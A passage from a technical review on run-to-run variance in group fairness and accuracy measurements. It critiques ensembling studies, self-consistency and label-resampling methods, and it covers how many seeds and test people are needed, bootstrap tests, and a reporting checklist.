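Ko and colleagues picked the classes on which the base model scored worst, then measured the gain from that same score. Some of those classes probably ranked among the worst because the base model had an unlucky run on them. Almost any other run would have scored better on them, with or without averaging, an effect called regression to the mean.

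The size of this selection bias can be estimated from the churn. Churn of 39.9% means that the average per-example variance is at most 0.20. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so if errors on different images are independent, the noise in one class's score has a standard deviation of at most about 4.5 points. The ten worst classes averaged 24 points below the overall accuracy. If class accuracies also roughly follow a bell curve, selection made these classes look at most about 2.6 points worse than they are in an average run. Most of the ensemble's 9.4-point gain would therefore remain. The bias would be larger if errors within a class tend to occur together in the same run.

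Much the same classes also came last with every architecture. Boy, girl, otter, seal and lizard were among the ten worst for all six CIFAR-100 architectures, and orange and motorcycle were among the ten best. Bad luck in one run would not produce such a consistent list. An easy way to avoid the bias would have been to choose the classes with one run and compare the ensemble with the average of the other runs.

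A more serious limitation is that no CIFAR-100 class is under-represented, so group size cannot explain why boys are harder to classify than oranges. The experiment is good evidence that predictions for hard classes change more between runs, but it does not test the effect of scarce training data.

### Blond men and small census groups

The same paper includes one experiment on a truly scarce group, blond men in CelebA. Ko and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise blond hair. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 92.02% for the base model to 94.04%, and accuracy on blond men from 9.44% to 21.80%. The researchers chose this group in advance, so the result avoids the selection problem that affects the worst classes.

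Of the 180 blond men in the test set, the base model correctly identified 17 (9.44%) and the ensemble about 39. If the base model was typical, majority voting can't explain an increase this large. A majority vote is right about someone only if at least half the runs are right, so its accuracy can be at most double the average run's, which here would be 18.9%, or 34 men. Either the base model was worse than the average run, or the ensemble averaged probabilities and a few confident runs outweighed a larger number of unsure ones. In the first case, part of the gain is again due to the choice of base model.

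The ensemble still misclassified about 141 of the 180 blond men. Predictions for some of these men change between runs, but the networks agree on the wrong answer for most of them. The model would therefore look fairly stable on this group if we measured only disagreement.

Ko and colleagues also tested census data, where some of the groups were tiny. With a small neural network, accuracy on high earners in the category "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" rose from 26.32% to 28.85%, with a standard deviation of 4.73 points. The percentages match a group of 19 people, so the average gain was about half a person. With decision trees, the largest gain was 3.84 points, or about one person, for high earners in the category "Other", which appears to have 25 members. With the trees, accuracy did not change for high-earning Black people or for the group of 19, although the paper's text describes an improvement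 for both. These results are too imprecise to support a claim about small groups.

When Ko and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, data order alone produced about as much variation in accuracy as all sources together on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Starting weights and data augmentation had little effect. In most cases, ensembles whose members differed only in data order also narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes the most. These results agree with the census experiments on fairness gaps. However, Ko and colleagues averaged the variation over all of training, including the early epochs with a high learning rate, so their ranking may not hold for finished models.

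### When ensembling helps the advantaged group

In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds for demographic groups. They trained 1,000 networks of five architectures and combined them into ensembles of ten. Some networks, trained on a collection of face photographs called FairFace, predicted a person's age group, gender or race. The researchers tested these on FairFace and on UTKFace, a similar collection from another source. Others predicted whether chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset showed signs of disease. Comparing results by age, gender and race gave fifteen tasks.

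The table shows some of the results. The gap is the difference in true positive rate between two groups, and the gain for chest X-rays is in AUC rather than accuracy.

| Task | Groups compared | Gain from ensembling (points) | Gap for an average single run (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, predicting age | Men and women | 2.2 | 15.3 | +1.7 |
| UTKFace, predicting age | Men and women | 1.5 | 24.0 | +1.5 |
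| UTKFace, predicting age | White and non-white | 1.5 | 18.2 | +1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Older and younger | 0.5 | 17.4 | +0.8 |
| FairFace, predicting gender | Older and younger | 1.4 | 11.4 | −0.7 |
| FairFace, predicting gender | White and non-white | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Ensembling improved overall performance in every task. It often widened the gap between groups, though in some tasks it narrowed it. The largest changes in the gap favoured the group that was already better off, and they occurred mostly where single networks had a substantial gap.

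Accuracy rose significantly for both groups in all the tasks, even where the gap between them widened. When the networks predicted age on FairFace, the ensemble found more of the positive cases among men but no more among women. False positives fell for both sexes and fell more for women, a benefit that the true positive rate does not measure.

Part of the change in the gap after averaging may come from the decision threshold as well as from unstable errors. Schweighofer and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks and more sensitive to the choice of threshold. When they set a separate threshold for each group, the ensemble's age gap on FairFace returned to about the level of a single network, with no loss of accuracy.

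### Why some groups gained more

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to predictive diversity, which measures how much the runs differ in the probability they give to the right answer. For one person, it is

log(average probability) − average of log(probability)

If two runs both give the right answer a probability of 0.7, the diversity is zero. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but the diversity is about 0.04. In tasks where ensembling significantly changed the gap between groups, the groups differed substantially in average diversity. In the other tasks, they hardly differed.

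This explanation is partly true by definition. The first term is the ensemble's log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, and the second is the average log-likelihood of its members. Diversity is therefore the amount by which averaging improves the log-likelihood. That improvement doesn't mathematically guarantee a higher true positive rate, so the link between diversity and fairness gaps is an empirical finding. However, it does not show why the runs disagree more about one group.

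A controlled experiment on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, addressed this. The networks had to distinguish T-shirts from shirts, and each example was two pictures joined together. In one group, the two pictures were identical. In the other, they were different pictures of the same kind of garment, so a network could learn to rely on either picture or on a mixture of both.

As intended, predictions varied more between runs for the group whose examples had two different pictures. This group was also the advantaged one, because its examples contained more information. Averaging ten networks raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% and widened the gap in true positive rate between the groups from 8.0 to 13.3 points. Nearly all the benefit went to the advantaged group, and the changes for the other group were not significant.

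In a second version, each example in one group was a picture joined to random noise, and each example in the other was a picture joined to a blend of noise and a second picture. When the blend was pure noise, the groups were identical and ensembling left the gap almost unchanged. As the second picture became clearer, ensembling changed the gap more.

| Share of the second picture in the blend | Gain in accuracy from ensembling (points) | Change in gap (points) |
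|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 20% | 1.7 | +1.4 |
| 40% | 2.5 | +3.7 |
| 100% | 3.0 | +5.5 |

The blend was all that changed between these versions, so the growing effect cannot be due to scarce examples of either group.

### Hard cases on which runs agree

The two ensemble papers have compatible results but opposite conclusions. Ko and colleagues write that fairness "naturally emerges" from ensembling, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues show that ensembling can widen gaps. In both papers, accuracy rose almost everywhere, and the groups on which runs disagreed more gained more. The papers differ in which groups those were. Ko and colleagues mostly compared hard classes with easy ones, while Schweighofer and colleagues compared demographic groups that each contained both hard and easy cases.

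Group size explains little of the effect in either paper. The CIFAR-100 classes are equal in size, and the clothing experiment produced the effect by changing the pictures. The face groups were not rare either, since FairFace was designed to be balanced and Schweighofer and colleagues divided people at age 40 to get groups of roughly similar size.

Difficulty explains the gains from ensembling better, but not completely. The group with only one picture of each garment was the hardest, yet it gained almost nothing, probably because its errors came from ambiguous pictures. When the only picture of a shirt looks like a T-shirt, every run tends to make the same mistake, so averaging does little to correct it. With two different pictures, one run may rely on the clear picture and another on the ambiguous one, and averaging combines what they learned.

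The important quantity is therefore the amount of a group's error that varies between runs. Difficulty usually increases this amount, because a model that is rarely wrong has few errors that can vary, but difficulty can also produce errors that every run shares. Scarce training data could have either effect, as in the regression example. For most blond men, the runs seem to have made the same errors.

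The definition of disagreement matters too. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (*Data as a Lever*, 2026) cite earlier studies that found more disagreement on tasks whose classes overlap more. But they prove that, under certain assumptions, more overlap leads to less disagreement when the comparison is between slightly different versions of one dataset. If the standard for an acceptable model stays fixed, fewer models meet it as overlap increases, so fewer conflicting predictions are possible. Their result is about every model that meets a standard, and repeated runs of one training procedure may behave differently.

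### Self-consistency and who gets arbitrary decisions

Other researchers measure disagreement about each person directly, which avoids the problem of gains and losses cancelling out. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same learning process give a person the same prediction. If B models give B₀ negative and B₁ positive predictions, the estimate is

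1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, the fraction of model pairs that agree on an example is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.495 if they split 50 to 51. Averaged over a group, this fraction is 1 minus the group's churn.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, on each of ten divisions of the data into training and test sets. They resampled the training data to produce the models, so their results mostly describe what would happen if a developer had collected different examples. Neal's experiments showed that variation from resampling can behave very differently from variation from the seed.

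On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their prediction was close to a coin toss. The distribution of self-consistency was effectively identical across racial groups, which means the predictions were about equally arbitrary for each group.

On Old Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency (the probability that two retrained models agree about a person) above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. The distance between the self-consistency distributions for men and women was 0.127. If self-consistency was lower for men across the whole distribution, two models would disagree about a man 12.7 percentage points more often than about a woman.

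The scarcity explanation predicts the opposite, because men are the larger group, but this result fits the higher noise that Chen and colleagues estimated for men. It is also consistent with the finding that predictions for high-earning women flip most between epochs, since high earners are a small share of women and their predictions can be unstable while those for most women are stable.

Self-consistency does not depend on the right answer, so a model can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. Cooper and colleagues also built an ensemble that abstains when self-consistency is too low. They report that most of the standard fairness datasets they tested were close to fair once they accounted for arbitrariness, before they applied any debiasing method. This is a reason to doubt fairness gaps measured with a single model. But someone else must decide the cases where the ensemble abstains,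 and the fairness of those decisions is unknown.

Ranking groups by disagreement is also risky if the groups are small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared several kinds of clinical model across many patient subgroups. The ranking of subgroups on validation data had a correlation of only 0.032 with the ranking on test data. The share of subgroups flagged also depended on which models were compared, rising from 5.7% for a random forest and a logistic regression to 42.4% for every pair among five models. These models differed in type, not just in seed, but a ranking based on retraining would need the same check on new patients.

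### Redrawing the labels

A model can also depend on chance in the outcomes it learned from. Two borrowers may each have had a 10% risk of missing a payment, but if only one missed it, the training data contain just that result and not the equal risks. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) examines how much a prediction would change if these outcomes had turned out differently. It defines a person's regret as the variance of their predicted probability across models retrained on labels redrawn at random from their true probabilities.

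Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the method uses the model's own predictions instead. It trains a model, draws new labels from the model's predicted probabilities, trains again, and repeats this many times. The variance of a person's predictions across these models is that person's estimated regret.

For logistic regression with two groups that share no features, where all n members of a group have the same probability p, regret is approximately

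p(1 − p)/n

This matches the earlier regression model without a penalty, in which fewer training examples always mean more variance. With p = 0.1, the standard deviation of predictions would be about 8 percentage points for a group of 14 people and 0.8 points for a group of 1,400.

George and colleagues found less tidy results in a bank marketing dataset of about 41,000 people, where they kept the real features but generated the labels from a known model. In three groups of 14, 16 and 80 people, some people had much higher regret than the rest of the dataset, and others had much lower regret than the theory predicted. The estimation procedure usually understated the highest regrets, so it was least reliable for the people it was most important to identify.

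The researchers also applied the method to 13 million US home loans, using a model built from decision trees. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Borrowers with a recorded late payment were more likely to have high regret.

Those borrowers are not a demographic group, and their regret may not be due to their small number. People who miss payments tend to have had a higher predicted risk, p, and p(1 − p) is about nine times as large at a risk of 10% as at 1%. Two groups of equal size could therefore differ ninefold in regret because one group's outcomes are harder to predict.

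Regret can also exist without any instability between seeds. Fully trained logistic regression, like ridge regression, normally gives the same predictions with every seed, even for people whose predictions would shift by many points if the labels were drawn again.

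## How many runs are needed and how to report the result

To find out whether a model is less stable on one group than on another, a researcher needs to know whether each run was right about each person in the test. Published papers seldom include this data. It can be stored as a table with a row for each run and a column for each person, which is the format Jordan's estimator uses. For 50 runs and 20,000 people, the table takes up only 125 kilobytes at one bit per cell. Saving the model's scores takes more space, but it also lets researchers see who was close to the threshold and calculate AUC. A separate list should give each person's group and correct label.

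| Figure for one group | How to calculate it from the group's columns |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Share of cells that are correct |
| Run-to-run spread | Standard deviation of the row averages |
| Test-sample noise | Average variance within a column, divided by the number of people |
| True run-to-run variance | Squared spread minus the noise, with Jordan's small correction |
| Evaluation uncertainty | Bootstrap over the columns of a single row |
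| Churn (two-way tasks) | Share of cells that differ between two rows, averaged over all pairs of rows |
| False negative rate and its spread | Error rates in the positive cases' columns only |
| Errors that every run makes | Share of columns with no correct cell |
| Trade-off with another group | Covariance between the two groups' row averages |

### How precisely a few runs measure the spread

A standard deviation from a few runs can be far from the long-run spread, which is the standard deviation over an unlimited number of runs on the same test set. If accuracy is normally distributed across runs, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% interval for the long-run spread, as the teaching text *Interval estimation for the variance* explains. If the two groups' results are independent, the last column of the table shows how many times larger one group's standard deviation must be than the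 other's for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Ratio between groups needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 1.2 |

Many papers report a mean and standard deviation over three seeds. If a group's accuracy is reported as "80% ± 1 point", the standard deviation over many runs could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points. A standard deviation from three runs is more likely to be too low than too high, and about 22% of the time it is less than half the long-run value. The ± 1 also doesn't measure the uncertainty in the average. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the average is ± 2.5 points with three runs and ± 0.7 points with ten.

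These intervals are too narrow if training occasionally fails, as it did for some of the hospital-note classifiers. If one run in ten fails, three runs have a 27% chance of including a failure, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 50 runs are almost certain to include one.

Three runs can also show no spread. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) ran machine-learning programs with three seeds each, and 77 of 111 programs in one set had exactly the same accuracy every time. A program's predictions can change while its accuracy stays the same, so the paper treats equal accuracy as insufficient evidence that a program ignores its seed. Extra seeds add no information about a method that does ignore its seed. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared five ways of training image classifiers, and two of them used a solver that gives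 the same answer with every seed.

### More runs or more people

Measuring the true variance takes more runs than measuring the spread, because the researcher must subtract the noise first. If V is the measured variance and T the true variance, the standard error of V with R runs is about V√(2/(R − 1)). For the estimate of T to be about twice its standard error, the researcher needs roughly

R = 1 + 8 × (V/T)²

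Suppose the true spread is 1 point and a test group of 200 people adds 2 points of noise. Then V is 5 squared points, T is 1, and about 200 runs are needed. With 800 people, the noise falls to 1 point and about 33 runs are enough. With 3,200 people, about 14 runs are enough, though the formula is rough for so few runs. Finding more members of a small group to test may therefore take fewer resources than training more models.

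Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, made a similar calculation for software agents that search small computer-generated maps for an object. He trained two kinds of network with the same 30 seeds and tested every model repeatedly on 64 maps. Evaluation noise made up only 25% of the variance between seeds in the difference in success rate between the networks, so adding seeds helped but repeating tests helped little. Noise made up 76% of the variance for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. Detecting a 10-point difference took about 11 seeds for the success rate but 93 for the verdict.

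The number of seeds needed also depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply. Measuring the average difference to within 5 points took 21 seeds for those 64 maps, but 178 for maps in general. No number of seeds was enough to measure one network's success rate on maps in general, because 64 maps were too few. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that a rule such as "use ten seeds" cannot be right in general. These numbers are for differences in average performance, and comparing variances usually takes more runs.

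Ginjala and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio of the highest to the lowest word error rate would take five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent. They describe these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude, since they had six runs. The required number grows with the variance, and the chi-squared interval for the variance implies that the accent figure could be between about 37 and 565.

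### Testing whether two groups differ

A bootstrap can test whether the true variance differs between two groups. The researcher randomly draws as many rows as the table has, with replacement, and keeps each row whole so that both groups' results come from the same runs. The researcher then draws people with replacement, separately within each group, and calculates the difference in true variance. Repeating both draws several thousand times gives a set of differences, and the middle 95% of them forms an interval. If the interval excludes zero, their true variances probably differ.

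Keeping rows whole matters because a bad run may lower accuracy for both groups. Sellam and colleagues apply the same principle in the Multi-Bootstrap, which uses each random draw of seeds and test examples for both models in a paired comparison. When they compared two pronoun-swapping methods, they found that resampling only runs or only test examples can make a result look more certain than it is.

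Resampling rows and columns independently is an older idea, which *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes in detail. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no bootstrap is exact for this kind of table and a finding that this method usually overstates the variance of an average only slightly. Those results are for averages and may not fully apply to a comparison of variances.

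Resampling people inflates the variance estimate. The new sample contains some people twice, and two copies of one person are right or wrong in exactly the same runs, which the estimator counts as a shared change in the model. In the earlier group of 200, with a measured variance of 9 squared points and an estimated true variance of 5, the resampled estimates would centre on about 9, as if nobody had subtracted the noise. Leaving out pairs of copies fixes this. Duplicate runs have a smaller, opposite effect, lowering the variance by a tenth when there are ten runs.

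No resampling method can make up for too few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine contains the same run three times and so has no variance.

A common mistake is to count people as if they were runs. Ten runs on the group of 200 people produce 2,000 predictions, but these are not independent because they come from only ten models and 200 people. The uncertainty in average accuracy is about 1.6 points, whereas a formula that assumes independence gives 0.76. Reveron-Fonseca avoids this by calculating one result per seed and never counting maps as extra runs.

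Recordings from the same speaker may also be correlated, so the analysis should account for this. When Ginjala and colleagues resampled whole speakers in their enlarged accent test, the bootstrap intervals changed by only 3% to 4%. The 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 speakers, so speakers who recorded more than once do not explain the variation between seeds. Fair-Speech has no speaker identifiers, so they could not repeat the check for ethnicity.

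### Worst groups, error rates and absolute gaps

Many papers report accuracy on whichever group did worst in each run. If several groups are about equally accurate, this figure mostly reflects bad luck. Octadion and colleagues calculate that the lowest of four equally accurate groups will average about one standard deviation below their shared mean. Suppose four groups each average 85% accuracy, with independent standard deviations of 3 points. Worst-group accuracy would average about 82%, with a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, so it would look both worse and steadier than any of the groups.

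Octadion and colleagues found this effect in their own results. Their classifiers gave each image a set of possible labels meant to include the correct one 90% of the time in every group. On the Waterbirds photographs, the lowest of the four groups in each evaluation averaged 86.6%. A simulation in which every group met the target gave 87.0%, so chance explains nearly all of the shortfall. No group came last in more than 41% of the evaluations.

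A researcher can avoid the problem by naming the group in advance, or by using half the runs and people to choose the group and the other half to measure it. The same applies to choosing runs. Ginjala and colleagues picked the two most different of their six seeds after seeing the results, and they present the difference between those two as a description rather than a test.

Comparing spreads is also difficult when groups have different error rates. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in the test, with error rates of 2% and 20%. If there is no true variance and the calibration condition holds, Jordan's shortcut gives spreads of 0.32 and 1 percentage points. The second group's spread is about three times as large in points, but the first group's is about three times as large relative to its error rate. A paper should report both measures, because the spread in points shows how many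 people are affected and the relative spread shows how much the error rate changed proportionally.

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether changes in the gaps they measured just followed changes in overall error. After they removed the trend with overall error across all runs, 81% of the variance between seeds remained for the ethnicity gap but only 4% for the accent ratio.

Noise also inflates absolute gaps. If a model serves two groups equally well, but one group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points and the other's hardly varies, the gap will be positive in some runs and negative in others. The gap averages zero, but its absolute value averages 2.4 points. Researchers should therefore average the signed gaps before taking an absolute value. This removes the noise that changes between runs, but not the noise from the choice of test people, who are the same in every run.

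Lum, Zhang and Bower (*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, 2022) showed that the bias affects most measures that summarise differences across many groups, including the gap between the best and worst. The measured variance between groups equals, on average, the real variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' figures. An ordinary bootstrap adds the sampling variance again, so they subtract it twice. On census data, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

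The bias is largest when some groups are tiny, as they often are when researchers combine several characteristics. In a diabetes dataset used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of these combined groups had fewer than 25 people. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* measures the largest difference between any two of eight groups. If all eight groups were truly equal and each group's figure had an uncertainty of 1 point, that difference would still average about 2.8 points.

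A fixed limit on the gap can give different answers for different splits of the same data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) split data into training and test sets in 20 random ways and audited a model each time. A limit of 10 percentage points on the gap in positive-decision rates flagged one small group in about half of the splits. The paper's own test, which accounts for group size, gave the same answer every time.

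### Changing only a group's training share

Researchers can't tell from any of these statistics why a group is unstable. To find out, they need the experiment outlined earlier, in which they replace some of a large group's training examples with examples from other groups.

Suppose the group has 20,000 training examples. The researchers could keep all of them, or 6,000, 2,000, 600 or 200, with the same number of training steps each time. One random set of 200 may be more useful than another, so they should draw about four subsets at each reduced size and train 50 runs on each subset and 50 on the full set. They would calculate the true variance within each subset, so that differences between subsets do not count as seed variance. This takes 850 runs, fewer than the 1,000 pairs of seeds that Amir and colleagues used for each of their tasks.

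The test group must also be large. Suppose it has 2,000 people, which leaves 0.5 points of noise, and the true spread rises from 0.5 points with all the training examples to 1 point with a tenth of them. With 50 runs at each level, the difference in true variance would be about 2.8 times its standard error. It would be only 1.2 times its standard error with ten runs at each level, and 0.8 times with 50 runs but only 200 people in the test group.

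Repeating the experiment on a second group would separate the effect of scarcity from that of difficulty. Varying the number of training examples from one group shows the effect of scarcity. Comparing the two groups at the same number of examples shows the effect of difficulty, along with anything else that distinguishes them.

Existing studies usually change several things together. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained models to predict people's occupations and found that gender gaps varied more when the training sample was smaller. But the model also labelled fewer people in the test set as surgeons (41, down from 903), which alone would make the noise nearly five times as large. In the speech experiments, the spread between seeds grew by 37% when the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours, then generally shrank with the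 more varied 960-hour set, so the amount of data alone does not explain the spread.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) come closer to the right design. They controlled how often a misleading cue appeared in each group's training examples, and tested on equal numbers of every combination of label, cue and group. But they studied bias-reduction methods rather than stability, and averaged their results over three seeds. An experiment on scarcity would vary each group's share of the training data instead of the cue's frequency, and use many more runs.

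### What recent papers report

Most recent papers on group accuracy use between three and ten runs. Octadion and colleagues used five seeds for their main results and three for a larger comparison. Their largest standard deviation in worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points. If that estimate came from five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would be 1.6 to 7.8 points, although the largest of many estimates is more likely to be too high than too low.

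They also excluded 33 of their 200 runs because worst-group accuracy was below a minimum set in advance, and they report the analysis with those runs included. Excluding the worst runs makes the results look more stable.

Their results also show that varying only the seed can miss a larger source of variation. In one setting, the share of correct label sets in the worst group had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds, but 3.6 points across random choices of the images used to set the thresholds.

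Suppose a paper reports worst-group accuracy on CelebA over ten seeds, with a spread of 0.5 points. The interval for that spread is 0.34 to 0.91 points, and the ten runs measure mean worst-group accuracy on this test set to within about 0.4 points. But if the worst group is the 180 blond men and accuracy is about 90%, testing on a different sample of blond men could easily change the result by 4 points. Comparisons between methods can also lack paired runs, as in *ProME*, which took its main comparison figures from other publications.

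Some papers use "seed" for more than training randomness. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), each of five seeds sets both the starting weights and the train-test split, so the standard deviation doesn't measure training randomness alone.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) uses a more informative format. For a correction method used with early warning systems, it lists each group's size and rates, along with the range of those rates over 20 seeds. The method relies on logistic regression, and the rates barely changed between seeds. For the 42 people of unknown gender, the true positive rate was 66.7% every time. The published rates are consistent with 18 positive cases in that group, so the evaluation uncertainty is about 11 points even though the range over seeds is zero.

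If the test group is large enough, three to ten runs can therefore support a claim that one method's average accuracy on that group is much higher than another method's. They can also reveal large instability, as the six speech runs did. They cannot show that a model is equally stable on two groups, and they can rarely show a moderate difference in stability.

### Reporting checklist

- State the number of runs, including any that failed or that you excluded.
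- List what changed between runs: starting weights, data order, dropout, hardware, training data or test data.
- Give each group's number of training examples, number of test people and number of cases behind each rate.
- Report each group's average and run-to-run spread, with an interval for the spread.
- Separate test-sample noise from true variance, and keep negative estimates.
- Report evaluation uncertainty, and resample people rather than their individual recordings or notes.
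- Compare groups within the same runs, and give an interval for the difference in true variance.
- Choose the groups and measures before seeing the results, and report signed gaps.
- Publish the table of predictions, with group labels if privacy allows.
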